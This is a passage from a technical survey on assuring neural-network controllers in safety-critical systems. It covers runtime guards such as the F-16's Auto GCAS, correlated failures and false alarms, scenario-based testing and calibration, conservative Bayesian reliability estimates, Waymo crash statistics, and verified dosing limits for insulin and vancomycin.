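The filter is more comfortable but intervenes earlier, even when the network would have slowed the car in time. Hobbs and colleagues add that it usually needs more computing power. Its rule is also harder to explain to an operator than "brake at the last moment".

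Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, with rewards for good results. A guard for such a controller is usually called a shield. It can override dangerous actions both during and after training, so a real robot can learn without destroying itself. The main alternative is to penalise dangerous behaviour during training, but this doesn't guarantee that the robot will act safely once it is in use.

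A shield gives a guarantee only if someone has verified it. Some shields rely on a safety certificate that is itself a trained network, and *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that correctness is not guaranteed unless the certificate is formally verified.

### Auto GCAS, a guard on the F-16

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness while turning an F-16 fighter at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. A guard called the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which had been in service on the F-16 for less than two years, then rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

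Hobbs and colleagues use Auto GCAS as their main example of Simplex. The pilot is the complex controller, and the backup is a single manoeuvre, a roll to wings level followed by a 5g pull. The system continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a stored terrain map. It carries out the manoeuvre when the predicted path, with a safety buffer, touches the mapped terrain.

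Auto GCAS's developers ranked preventing collisions third among their requirements, after doing no harm and not interfering. The system must not activate during landing or refuelling, for example, or act on data from a failed sensor. If the navigation system wrongly indicated that the aircraft was upside down, the recovery manoeuvre could fly it into the ground.

In 1995, researchers had pilots fly towards the ground and start a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable, to find out what pilots would regard as interference. The developers used the results to set a limit of 1.5 seconds before the moment when a recovery manoeuvre, if started then, would just scrape the ground. An activation within these 1.5 seconds does not count as a nuisance, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. At 400 knots, the aircraft covers about 300 metres in that time.

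Hobbs and colleagues report that the system is 98 percent reliable. If this means that it prevents 98 of every 100 crashes that would otherwise happen, it reduces crashes by a factor of fifty. That is far below the reliability that civil aviation demands of its most critical systems, but it is still valuable in a last defence behind a trained pilot.

The case shows that Simplex can work outside the laboratory, but not that it works with a neural network in control. Auto GCAS also has an unusually easy task, because the ground does not move and is already mapped. NASA's work with drones comes closer to the neural-network case. Ancel (2024) describes flight tests of safety functions for urban drones. These functions run independently of an unassured autopilot and can start an emergency procedure automatically or through the pilot.

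### When the guard and the network fail together

Suppose a network fails dangerously 10⁻⁴ times an hour, or once in 10,000 hours, and its guard misses one failure in 1,000. If the guard's misses are unrelated to whatever makes the network fail, dangerous failures get through at a rate of

10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷ an hour.

If shared causes make the guard miss one failure in 10, the rate is 10⁻⁵ an hour, a hundred times higher.

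For comparison, Bloomfield and Rushby put the fatal accident rate of American cars at a little over 10 per billion miles, or roughly 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 30 miles per hour. If every failure that got past the guard were fatal, the guarded car would be about three times safer than an ordinary car in the independent case and about thirty times more dangerous in the other case.

A small overlap between the network's failures and the guard's can account for most of the combined failure rate. Suppose 1 percent of the network's failures happen in conditions that also blind the guard, such as low sun, and the guard misses one in 1,000 of the rest. The combined rate is then about 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ an hour, eleven times what it would be if the failures were independent. If the guard missed only one in 10,000 of the rest, the rate would still be about 1.0 × 10⁻⁶. Engineers would reduce the rate far more by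 finding a sensor that works in low sun.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider it simplistic to multiply the failure rates of the network and the guard, and see no feasible way to show that the failures are independent. To confirm that the guard misses only one failure in 1,000, engineers would need to see it catch about 3,000 real failures of the network in a row, which would take some 30 million hours of driving. They could provoke failures in a simulator instead, but would find only the shared causes that the simulator includes. Some situations are hard for any component. In San Francisco, a human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw them under a Cruise self-driving taxi, which dragged them several yards. Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that any test set would have contained such a case.

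They see a stronger argument when a guard is so simple that it may contain no faults. Suppose engineers are 99.9 percent confident that it has none. If they are right, the guard stops every network failure. If they are wrong, at worst it stops none, and failures get through at a rate of 10⁻⁴ an hour. The average over both possibilities is at most 10⁻⁷ an hour, whatever causes the network to fail. But this average reflects the engineers' confidence rather than the failure rate on the road, because a design fault, if there is one, is in every car. The argument also assumes that the guard receives correct information about its surroundings.

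### Guards that need perception

A guard needs information about the system's state. For an aircraft that must stay inside a block of airspace, an ordinary navigation system provides that information, and a conventional autopilot can turn the aircraft back at the boundary. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a system assuredly guarded because the guard contains no learned component.

A car's guard needs the positions of other road users, and if it gets them from the main system's network, it misses whatever the network misses. Bloomfield and Rushby criticize several published safety layers for self-driving cars for this reason, because those layers check the car's actions against the main system's picture of the world.

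Radar with automatic emergency braking avoids the problem, since it can detect an obstacle without classifying it. But Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which current systems were somewhat effective against rear-end collisions but not at all effective against sideways collisions at junctions. They also mention a study in which American regulators used 37 categories to classify 5.9 million accidents. A guard may not need to recognise all 37, however, because a car about to crash can do little except brake or swerve.

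**Diverse sensors.** The guard can have its own sensors, or its own software for interpreting the shared ones. It can also use a simpler picture that treats every object as an obstacle with a generous box around it. This might have helped in March 2018, when an Uber test car in Arizona killed a pedestrian who was walking with a bicycle. The car had cameras, radar and lidar (a laser scanner), and the radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The system then kept switching her classification between "vehicle", "other", "bicycle" and "unknown", and failed to predict her path. More sensors do not help if the software combines their data badly. Bloomfield and Rushby say that better methods have since replaced Uber's, but nobody knows how to provide assurance for them.

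They are more hopeful about a design in which the car uses its current picture of the road to predict what the sensors should detect next. If a vehicle ahead suddenly disappears from the data, the system looks for an explanation, such as a white lorry against the clouds that is hiding it. Constantly comparing the predictions with the sensor data would give some warning that the picture is wrong, but they expect it to justify only modest confidence.

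Nuclear power stations have a control system for normal operation, a limitation system that keeps the plant within safe bounds, and a shutdown system. The safety case relies on the shutdown system, and the limitation system makes shutdowns rarer. Bloomfield and Rushby propose the same layered design for cars. In their example, the main system identifies an object as a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it. An emergency brake would detect only an obstruction and stop the car violently. A middle layer, which uses different learned perception, detects a possible hazard earlier and changes lanes.

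The learned guard has to meet a much lower standard in this arrangement. If the main system would trigger the emergency brake once every 100 hours and the middle layer prevents nine out of ten of these events, the brake acts once every 1,000 hours. If the middle layer fails together with the main system, passengers will have a rougher ride, but the emergency brake still protects them. Shared failures are fatal only where there is a gap in the emergency brake's coverage, and that gap is still large at junctions.

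**Checkable outputs.** Some results are much easier to check than to produce. If a learned component designs a timetable, an ordinary program can confirm that no two trains need the same platform at once, however the component found the solution. The check fails if a design is too unusual for the checking tool. Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of an asymmetric aeroplane that an aerodynamic simulator cannot handle. For a car, this approach covers planning but not perception, because a program can check a path against a list of objects but has nothing to check the list against.

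Engineers can build several simple guards, each for a very narrow set of operating conditions. Bloomfield and Rushby call such a set a micro-ODD, a small part of the full operational design domain (ODD). One of their examples is "forward collisions on highways at less than 80 mph". A guard for dense traffic might use radar and emergency braking, while one for open motorways could use a camera to look further ahead and slow the vehicle earlier.

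The system then needs a selector to choose the right guard. In their workshop paper, Bloomfield and Rushby expect the selector will probably need machine learning, though in their later report they consider it conceivable to do without. Telling a motorway from a city street is easier than finding every pedestrian, and a map could help. But a selector error may leave the car with the wrong guard when it needs one, so the selector's errors belong in the same calculation as the guard's.

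Changing the task is sometimes easier. For example, a driverless shuttle bus does not need sophisticated perception if it runs on its own fenced track instead of sharing the road.

### False alarms

A guard that checks ten times a second makes 36,000 decisions an hour. If one decision in a million is a false alarm, the car brakes for no reason about once every 28 hours. The network in the earlier example fails once every 10,000 hours, so there are about 360 false alarms for each real one. If one in 1,000 of these sudden stops causes a rear-end collision, the guard causes 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ accidents an hour. That is fewer than the 10⁻⁴ dangerous failures of the unguarded network, but far more than the 10⁻⁷ that get past the guard in the independent case. These figures are illustrative, but they show that a guard with an excellent detection rate can become the main source of accidents.

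False alarms also make users trust the guard less. One pilot told the developers of Auto GCAS that a single unnecessary recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. Lift doors, by contrast, can reopen whenever something might be in the way, because a false alarm delays passengers by only a few seconds and they can take the stairs instead.

The main controller also has to take a sensitive guard into account. Bloomfield and Rushby describe a self-driving car that correctly judges a manoeuvre to be safe but has to choose a worse one, because the better one would trigger the emergency brake. They conclude that engineers must design all the layers together. This partly undermines the idea that engineers can verify the guard once and then change the network freely, which is one attraction of the approach. The safety proof still holds when the network changes, but the guard may intervene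 unnecessarily more often.

### When there is no safe state to fall back on

A railway interlocking can set every signal to red, and a car can usually stop. Hobbs and colleagues describe fallbacks for vehicles that cannot stop. An aeroplane can circle in clear airspace, and a spacecraft can enter an orbit that keeps it away from other spacecraft without using fuel. The aeroplane can circle only while its fuel lasts, so it also needs a backup that can land it.

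Even stopping is not always safe. San Francisco has reported dozens of incidents in which robotaxis got in the way of emergency services, and a car that stops in a tunnel or on a level crossing may be in more danger than before. Whether a state is a safe fallback depends on the surroundings, so the system still has to perceive them correctly.

In other tasks, the backup has to keep doing the job. Phan and colleagues tested their design on an artificial pancreas, a device that gives insulin to people with diabetes. Too much insulin and too little are both dangerous, so the device cannot just switch itself off. A backup can give cautious doses by a fixed rule, though it controls blood sugar less well than the network.

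A network that looks for tumours in medical scans has no conventional backup, so a guard can at best pass doubtful cases to a doctor. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that people who supervise automation tend either to ignore it or to trust it completely.

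## The case for engineering the data and testing each scenario

A car's guard needs the positions of other road users, and often only a learned component can find them, so engineers still need to establish how well that component works. The National Academies committee thinks verification of large perception networks has to rely on testing, because existing proof methods do not scale to networks of this size and certify robustness only against narrow kinds of disturbance. It based this view on the 2023 verification competition. The tools have improved since then, but their proofs about photographs still cover only tiny changes, not the effects of rain, dusk and dirt on a road camera's images.

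Machine-learning developers usually start with an existing data set, train on part of it and report the average accuracy on the rest. The committee wants engineers to start instead with the situations that the system must handle, specify data for each one, and confirm at the end that the system performs well enough in all of them.

### How an average hides a dangerous scenario

Suppose a network makes errors on 0.1 percent of images in ordinary light and on 20 percent in low sun, and that low sun accounts for 1 percent of what the car sees. The overall error rate is

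0.99 × 0.1% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 0.3%.

Two thirds of these errors happen in low sun. A car that misses one in five pedestrians when the sun is low is dangerous, but the average doesn't show this.

Ordinary training tends to produce such networks. The committee explains that statistical learning lowers average error by accepting worse performance on rare cases to improve performance on common ones. The average error therefore changes with the mix of cases. If the same car moves to a city where low sun accounts for 10 percent of its driving, its error rate rises to 2.1 percent. Medical imaging has the same problem when developers train a system on data from a university hospital, and a hospital with very different patients, such as military veterans, then uses it.

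Testing each scenario separately can also require fewer images. To support an error rate below 1 percent in low sun, engineers need about 300 low-sun test images without an error. If they drew images at random from all driving, and 1 percent of those had low sun, they would need about 30,000 to get 300 with low sun.

### The scenario catalogue

The process begins with a catalogue that divides the ODD into operating scenarios, such as merging onto an expressway. An entry may specify the weather, parked vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. The catalogue should include any deliberate attacks that the system has to withstand.

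Engineers have to decide how finely to divide the ODD. Twenty manoeuvres, five kinds of weather, four levels of light and three densities of traffic already give 1,200 combinations, and distinguishing four road surfaces would make 4,800. An entry that is too broad hides bad cases, as "rain" might hide rain at night, but engineers cannot collect enough data for each entry if the entries are too narrow.

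The committee asks for an exhaustive catalogue, but it also describes roads as an open world, in which new kinds of object appear even inside the ODD. Engineers can make a catalogue exhaustive on paper by adding an entry for everything else, but they cannot test that entry properly because they do not know what belongs in it.

The required error rate can differ between situations. Missing a pedestrian on a crossing is worse than missing a traffic cone, so the committee recommends cost-sensitive learning, which penalises more serious errors more heavily during training.

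### How much data each scenario needs

For each scenario and each learned component, engineers specify how much training data they need and how it must vary. They collect a trial set, train on larger and larger portions of it, and plot accuracy against the amount of data to get a learning curve.

Suppose the error rate in one scenario falls from 8 percent with 10,000 images to 4 percent with 40,000. If it keeps halving each time the data quadruple, the network will need 640,000 images to reach 1 percent and 64 million to reach 0.1 percent. Long before that, it may be cheaper to deal with the remaining errors elsewhere in the design, for example by adding a sensor or lowering the car's speed.

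The curve may also flatten out, because more data reduces only epistemic uncertainty, which comes from having seen too few examples. That leaves aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noisy sensors, inconsistent labels or a parked van that blocks the view. Engineers can reduce some of it by buying a better camera or checking the labels again, but a better camera won't show what is behind the van.

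### Calibrated uncertainty

Since the network will make errors, the car's other systems need an estimate of how reliable each output is. A network is calibrated if it is right as often as its stated probabilities imply. If it assigns a probability of 0.99 to a set of places where a pedestrian might go next, the pedestrian should go to one of them 99 percent of the time. The car can then act on the uncertainty. When it can't identify an object 100 metres ahead, it should slow down and check again at closer range, and at night it could also turn up its headlights.

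Engineers usually correct the probabilities after training. Temperature scaling divides all of a classifier's scores by one number before converting them to probabilities, and a number above 1 lowers an overconfident network's confidence. Engineers choose only this number, so they need little data, but the data must resemble what the car will encounter in use.

Another method, conformal prediction, returns a set of labels that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 99 percent. The set might contain only "fox squirrel" for a clear photograph, but include several other animals for a blurred one. This guarantee is also an average over all images. If 5 percent of images show fog, the sets could be right 80 percent of the time in fog and every time elsewhere, and still be right 99 percent of the time overall. The committee therefore has engineers measure calibration within each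 scenario.

Calibration is least developed for complicated outputs, such as predicted paths. The National Academies committee writes that engineers currently calibrate these outputs case by case, and it lists the lack of a general method as a research gap. A car that predicts a pedestrian's path can check the prediction within a few seconds, so it could keep adjusting its calibration as it drives.

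### Novelty detectors and ODD detectors

The committee wants every learned component to have its own *novelty detector*, which raises an alarm when an input is unlike those the component was trained on. The detector compares the network's internal representation of an object with its representations of known objects.

This works only if the two representations differ. A classifier learns to represent only what it needs to separate its training classes. If size is enough to tell cars from lorries in the training data, the network may represent size and little else, and it would then represent a car-sized hay bale much as it represents a car. Training on more varied images helps, but it does not guarantee that the network represents every feature that could distinguish a new object.

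Collecting data for the detector is awkward because once engineers have pictures of a novel object, they will usually want to train on them, and the object is then no longer novel. The committee suggests the following procedure:

1. List the ways in which objects might vary, such as the height, colour and speed of vehicles.
2. Collect or synthesise examples that vary in these ways.
3. Withhold some kinds of object from training, and measure how often the detector raises an alarm for them.
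4. Repeat with more kinds in the training data, and extrapolate from the results to estimate the detector's error rate in use.

The estimate is valid only if the withheld objects are representative of future surprises. The committee acknowledges that nobody can check this before the system goes into use.

An ODD detector is easier to build because engineers know what they are looking for. A car restricted to freeways in daytime and good weather can use satellite positioning to check which road it is on and a camera to check for daylight and fog. The engineers collect examples of all the ways the car could leave its ODD and train a classifier on conditions inside and outside it. They then choose how sensitive to make the classifier. Suppose the car spends 1 percent of its time in fog. If the detector raises an alarm in 99 percent of foggy minutes and 1 percent of clear ones, half of its alarms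 are false.

### Tests for spurious correlations

A network can do well in every scenario for the wrong reasons. The committee mentions a network that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow behind the bears. A test set from the same source would not reveal this, because its bears would also stand in snow.

Engineers can look for such shortcuts with mutation tests, which change something irrelevant in an image but not the object itself. If the network labels a dog as a bear when somebody pastes snow behind it, the network has learned to rely on the background. Explanation tools, which show the parts of an image that most influenced the answer, can suggest which changes to try, though they take a lot of human labour. Once engineers find a shortcut, they can add pictures of dogs in snow and bears on grass to the training data so that the background no longer predicts the answer.

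However, they have to think of the background first. The committee would like a guarantee that everything a network learns has a causal basis, but methods that aim for this often require controlled interventions in the data, which may be hard to arrange in safety-critical work.

### A separate team with its own data

If the same people collect the training and test data, they will probably leave the same things out of both. A team that works only in cities without trams will train and test its network on data that contains no trams.

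The committee therefore wants a separate verification team that writes its own data requirements and collects its own data. It also suggests having several teams draw up requirements independently. If their lists largely agree, that is some evidence that they are right, although teams with the same background may miss the same things. Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson (2019), in *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle*, likewise require test data produced independently of the training data. They add that the test set may include cases that are chosen for a particular purpose and would be inappropriate in the training set.

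Much of this process is still a proposal. The committee calls scenario-driven development promising but gives no example of a system that has gone through all of it. It finds few public data sets for safety-critical tasks, and little in standards or engineering practice on how to evaluate learned components once they are part of a larger system.

### What failure-free tests can show

Suppose each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others. The chance of n trials without a failure is

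(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−pn).

This falls to 5 percent when pn = ln 20, which is about 3. A system that fails with probability p or more therefore has at most a 5 percent chance of passing 3/p trials in a row. If it passes them all, engineers can claim a failure rate below p with 95 percent confidence. To make the same claim, they need about 4.7/p trials in total if one fails and about 6.3/p if two fail.

If a catalogue had 1,000 scenarios, all with error rates exactly at their limits, about 50 would still pass by luck.

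Engineers may also want to predict how the system will behave next. Suppose that before testing they consider every value of p between 0 and 1 equally likely, which statisticians call a uniform prior. After n failure-free trials, the probability density of p is (n + 1)(1 − p)ⁿ. Averaging the chance of n more failure-free trials over this density gives

(n + 1)/(2n + 1).

After n trials without a failure, the probability of another n without one is 2/3 when n is 1 and barely more than 1/2 when n is 1,000. Bloomfield and Rushby use the same result as a rule of thumb that, without other information, n hours without a failure give only even odds of another n hours without one.

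For a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ an hour, testing would therefore have to last about 10⁹ hours, or around 115,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take more than a century, and reaching 95 percent confidence would triple the time.

Testing each scenario separately reduces the test hours needed for rare scenarios. If a situation takes up a millionth of all driving time, the car can fail once in every 1,000 hours of it and still add only 10⁻⁹ failures an hour to the total. About 3,000 failure-free hours in a simulator or on a test track could support that failure rate, if the tests resemble the real situation closely enough. But ordinary driving takes up nearly all the time, so its failure rate must be near 10⁻⁹ an hour, and dividing it into scenarios does not reduce the test hours.

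These calculations also assume that engineers draw the tests at random from real operating conditions and judge each result correctly, and that the future will be like the past. Judging the results can be difficult. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) consider a monitor that either allows a car's planned action or intervenes. If the car brakes and no crash follows, the braking may have prevented one or been unnecessary, so engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking.

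Salako and Muhammad give the example of a log of 50,000 decisions in one narrow scenario, with two missed dangers and two false alarms. The observed rate of missed dangers is 4 × 10⁻⁵ per decision, and the 95 percent upper limit is about three times as high. If the log recorded these events only as four failures, engineers would not know how many had been dangerous. Salako and Muhammad show that claims based on such coarse records can be dangerously optimistic even when engineers try to use the records conservatively.

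### Conservative Bayesian inference

A uniform prior treats a carefully engineered system as if nobody knew anything about it. *Conservative Bayesian inference* (CBI) lets engineers use what they know. They state only the beliefs they can justify, and the method uses the least favourable prior consistent with those beliefs.

Suppose engineers examine a conventional system and are 95 percent confident that it contains no faults. They then test it for n hours without a failure and want to know the chance of another 10n. The failure rate of any fault is unknown. A high rate would probably have shown up in the test, and a very low rate would probably not cause a failure in the next 10n hours. The least favourable rate lies between these, at about one failure every 4n hours. Even assuming that rate for any fault, the chance of another 10n hours without a failure is about 96 percent. With a uniform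 prior and the same test, it would be only 9 percent.

Nearly all of the 96 percent comes from the 95 percent confidence the engineers had before the test. Bloomfield and Rushby accept such confidence in conventional systems, but the method is harder to justify for a learned component. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that nobody can expect driving software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning for a complex task.

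Engineers can start from a weaker belief instead. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) describes a prior of the form "the failure rate is below g with probability θ", together with a lower limit on the rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) compares this approach, called conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), with an earlier study by the RAND Corporation. About 1.09 people died per 100 million miles driven on American roads in 2013, so by the 3/p rule a self-driving fleet must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show that it is at least as good as human drivers. With the prior beliefs in the paper's example, CBI requires only 69 million.

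The advantage disappears if there are fatalities. To show that a fleet's fatality rate is 20 percent lower than that of human drivers, RAND's method needs about 5 billion miles. A fleet just meeting that target would be expected to have around 43 fatalities over that distance. If 43 occur, CBI requires ten to twenty times as many miles as the other methods.

CBI also usually assumes that trials are independent, which Salako and Muhammad call approximate at best. A car, for example, makes many decisions about the same pedestrian within a second. Researchers have extended CBI to correlated trials, so engineers can at least check how much their conclusion depends on assuming independence.

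### Staged deployment

Few copies of a new system are in use at first, so engineers do not need evidence for its whole lifetime before deploying it. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, a system must eventually run for 10⁹ hours but will run for only 10⁵ in its first year. With strong prior confidence and CBI's factor of ten, 10⁴ hours of testing are enough to begin deployment. Failure-free operation in the first year then supports a larger fleet in the second, and so on.

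The safety researcher Philip Koopman objects to this practice when only testing and accumulated experience support it. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, he accepts it when engineers have good prior reasons for confidence. He also notes that early users bear more risk than later ones. Bloomfield and Rushby think this is ethically sound as long as the early risk is already tolerable.

Updates are a further problem for learned components, because the calculation assumes that next year's system will behave like this year's, and a company may retrain its networks many times in a year. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* concludes that each version needs some road testing of its own. Salako and Muhammad mention methods for reusing evidence from an old version if engineers can argue that the new one is no worse. That argument is hard to make after retraining, which can improve performance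 in one scenario and worsen it in another. The catalogue helps because engineers can repeat every scenario's tests on the new version before they release it.

If a failure occurs, the argument from failure-free operation no longer applies. Commercial aviation responds by investigating every incident and ordering repairs. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model in which this practice greatly improves safety in the long run, even when the fleet keeps flying in the meantime and some repairs are imperfect.

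### Road data from a driverless fleet

Waymo, the American robotaxi company, publishes the most evidence of this kind. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. The company compares its cars' crashes, regardless of fault, with those of human drivers over the same distance.

| Crash severity | Expected at the human rate | Waymo | Reduction | Approximate 95% interval |
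|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The counts follow from Waymo's published percentages and differences. The intervals come from a Poisson calculation, which is standard for counts of rare events, and treat the human rate as exactly known. They account for random variation but not for errors in the comparison.

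The comparison group is all drivers of passenger vehicles on surface streets in the same counties. Waymo gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the injury-crash figures for human drivers, because an estimated 32 percent of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74 percent. Waymo does not adjust for the time of day, although crash rates are higher late at night.

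The human group includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the figures do not show whether Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data for that comparison. Insurance claims allow a slightly stricter comparison, with human drivers of the latest generation of vehicles. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports a study of 25.3 million miles in which Waymo's cars had 90 percent fewer injury claims than those drivers and 92 percent fewer than drivers in general.

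Within this comparison, the data are conclusive for injuries and airbag deployments. They are also convincing for serious injuries, although that result is based on only about three crashes. Waymo doesn't count a crash in that category until it has the police report, but even with six more such crashes, the reduction would be 84 percent.

Waymo says it has driven too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it does not report fatal crashes separately. At the 2013 national fatality rate, about three people would have died over the distance Waymo has driven, so even no deaths would not quite show with 95 percent confidence that the cars match human drivers. Bloomfield and Rushby think the public may demand that self-driving cars be 100 times safer than human drivers. Showing that by the 3/p rule would take 27.5 billion miles without a fatality, about a hundred times what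 Waymo has driven.

Waymo also divides its crashes by type, and the results again differ widely from the average. At intersections, it had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles where human drivers would have had 404. For front-to-rear injury crashes, the figures were 88 and 169, a reduction of only 48 percent. These crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, but the published counts do not show how often the Waymo car was in front. For head-on crashes with an airbag deployment, the figures were 9 and 13, too few to show a difference.

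These results apply to the places and software that produced them. The cars drive on city streets that Waymo has mapped in advance, as Quartz (2026) notes, and none of the cities has much snow. The totals combine many software releases, so a worse recent release might not show up for some time. They also measure the complete service, including the staff who give the cars guidance remotely, so they are little help in estimating the error rate of any one network. Waymo uses its safety case to decide beforehand whether a release is safe enough, and treats the road data as a later check.

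### How a safety case combines the evidence

Bloomfield and Rushby describe a safety case as a hierarchy of claims. Engineers divide the main claim into smaller ones until evidence can support each directly. For a car that must detect pedestrians, they could write the main claim as a bound on the overall rate of misses:

rate ≤ e₁p₁ + e₂p₂ + … + e₀.

Here eᵢ is the share of encounters that belong to scenario i, pᵢ is the upper limit on the error rate in that scenario, as established by its tests, and e₀ is the share of encounters that fit no tested scenario. The formula uses the worst case for e₀, in which the car misses every pedestrian.

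In the low-sun example, suppose that retraining brings the error rate in low sun below 1 percent. The two scenarios together then contribute about 0.11 percent. If one encounter in 1,000 fits no tested scenario, e₀ adds 0.1 percent and nearly doubles the total. Further tests of the known scenarios would not reduce that 0.1 percent. The engineers would need a broader catalogue of scenarios, or a novelty detector that makes the car slow down in time.

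Each term needs different evidence. Driving records support the shares, the separate team's tests support the error rates, and the catalogue and monitoring of the car in use support the claim that e₀ is small. The engineers also need to justify the test data. Ashmore and colleagues survey the evidence available at four stages: managing the data, training the model, verifying it and deploying it. If verification fails, engineers return to the data or the training.

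In *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021) derive the main claim from a tolerable risk for the whole system, such as a risk no higher than a human operator's. They use hazard analysis and a fault tree, a diagram of the combinations of failures that lead to an accident, to work out how often each component may fail. For a classifier, this gives a limit on the probability of misclassifying a random input.

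To estimate that probability, they divide the inputs into small regions, weight each region by how often its inputs occur in operation, and estimate the share of those inputs that the network gets wrong. The verifiers also use local robustness, but they reject a region if it contains a single counterexample. Dong and colleagues consider the share more useful because every practical application accepts some risk. The result can also serve as the prior belief that CBI requires. The weights are difficult to set for images because engineers would have to know how often each kind of image occurs.

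A safety case written before release can go out of date after the system is deployed. *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems* (Asaadi, Denney and Pai, 2020) therefore continuously computes the probability that one of the case's claims holds. Its example is an aircraft that taxis by camera, much like TaxiNet, and must stay within 2 metres of the runway's centreline. A statistical model uses the network's estimates, the camera image and the output of a detector for unusual images to calculate the probability that the aircraft is within this limit. The aircraft could use this probability to determine when to take precautions.

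When the observations are unlike the data used to build the model, it assigns equal probability to each of its nine possible ranges of position. Seven of the nine lie within 2 metres of the line, so the model gives a 78 percent probability that the aircraft is within 2 metres of the line even when it has no information about the aircraft's position. An alarm based on this probability therefore needs a threshold well above 78 percent. The model and the network also learned from the same collection of simulated airports and weather, so a condition missing from that collection could cause errors in both.

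## Which properties to choose, and whether the right ones can be written down

Engineers who build a safety case have to decide which properties its smaller claims should be about. The four views differ on this, with proposals ranging from local robustness to an error rate in each scenario. A car can contain a robust network with a low average error rate and still hit someone, so engineers need a reason to think the property they check is related to the harm.

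They can find that reason by working down from the harm:

1. Start from a hazard.
2. State a property of the whole system that excludes it.
3. Find every component that could violate that property.
4. Write down what each of them must guarantee.
5. Check that the guarantees together imply the system property.

Step 5 is itself a small proof. If it fails, a requirement is missing or too weak, and verifying the components will not help.

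### An insulin pump

An artificial pancreas measures a diabetic's glucose every few minutes, and a controller decides how much insulin to pump in. Suppose the controller is a neural network. *A Review of Safety and Design Requirements of the Artificial Pancreas* names overdosing and underdosing as the main hazards. Overdosing is more urgent because, according to *Algorithms for a Single Hormone Closed-Loop Artificial Pancreas*, the greatest short-term risk is low blood glucose, which comes largely from too much insulin or from exercise.

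No controller can guarantee the obvious system property, that glucose never falls below 70 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL). A patient who runs for an hour after a dose may fall below 70 even if the pump delivers nothing more. The property has to concern what the pump controls, so we can require that insulin from the pump never takes a resting patient below 70.

Let G be the glucose level, I the insulin that the pump has delivered but that has not yet acted, and d the next dose. Both amounts leave out the background insulin that the body needs to keep glucose steady. If each unit lowers glucose by at most s, the level cannot fall below G − s(I + d), and the property becomes

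G − s(I + d) ≥ 70.

Five things could violate it, and each needs a guarantee or an assumption:

- The sensor's reading g is at most e too high.
- The program that tracks earlier doses never underestimates I.
- The network never asks for more than (g − e − 70)/s − I, and asks for nothing if that number is negative.
- The pump never delivers more than the network asks for.
- The patient's sensitivity to insulin stays at or below s.

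The true level G is at least g − e, so any dose within the limit leaves G − s(I + d) at 70 or above. Between doses, each unit of insulin that acts lowers G by at most s and reduces I by one unit, so G − sI does not fall. If a patient starts with G − sI at 70 or more, G therefore stays at 70 or above after any number of doses.

Suppose the glucose sensor reads 180 mg/dL, its error is assumed to be at most 20, each unit of insulin is assumed to lower glucose by 50, and 0.8 units from earlier doses have still to act. A dose of 1 more unit meets the network's requirement, but it can still be dangerous if either assumption is wrong. If the sensor reads 40 too high, the patient's glucose falls from 140 to 50. If the sensor is within its limit but exercise has raised the patient's sensitivity to 70 per unit, glucose may fall from 160 to 34, and the patient could lose consciousness.

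The network's requirement is linear in g, I and d, so existing verifiers can check it over the whole range of inputs. A guard could also enforce it with one line of code that reduces any dose above the limit to the limit. Once engineers know the right bound, they may not need a proof about the network, except to show that the guard will rarely have to reduce a dose.

None of this prevents underdosing, because a network that never gives insulin meets the requirement, just as an interlocking that keeps every signal at red meets its safety requirement. The five steps need to be repeated for underdosing.

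### A machine-checked chain for an antibiotic

*Vancomycert* (Sirman, Conway and colleagues, 2026) carries out all five steps for a network that doses vancomycin, an antibiotic that can damage the kidneys at high concentrations. The system property is that the drug's concentration in the blood never exceeds a limit C, however many doses the patient receives. The network has two hidden layers of 128 and 64 ReLUs. It receives the drug's concentration and the patient's temperature, white blood cell count, age and weight, and proposes a dose every 12 hours.

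The patient model treats the body as a single container that absorbs and eliminates the drug at fixed rates. In this model a dose D raises the concentration by at most kD, where k depends only on the patient. The network f must therefore satisfy

c + k·f(c) ≤ C for every concentration c from 0 to C.

The rest of the proof is by induction. The concentration is within the limit at each dose, and the new dose cannot push it over. The drug already in the blood only declines, as long as the doses are far enough apart for the previous one to have peaked. Sirman and colleagues used the verifier Marabou to check that the network meets the requirement. They used Rocq, a program that checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that the requirement implies the system property. Both tools used the same specification, which reduces the risk that the network satisfies one version of the property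 and the system proof relies on another.

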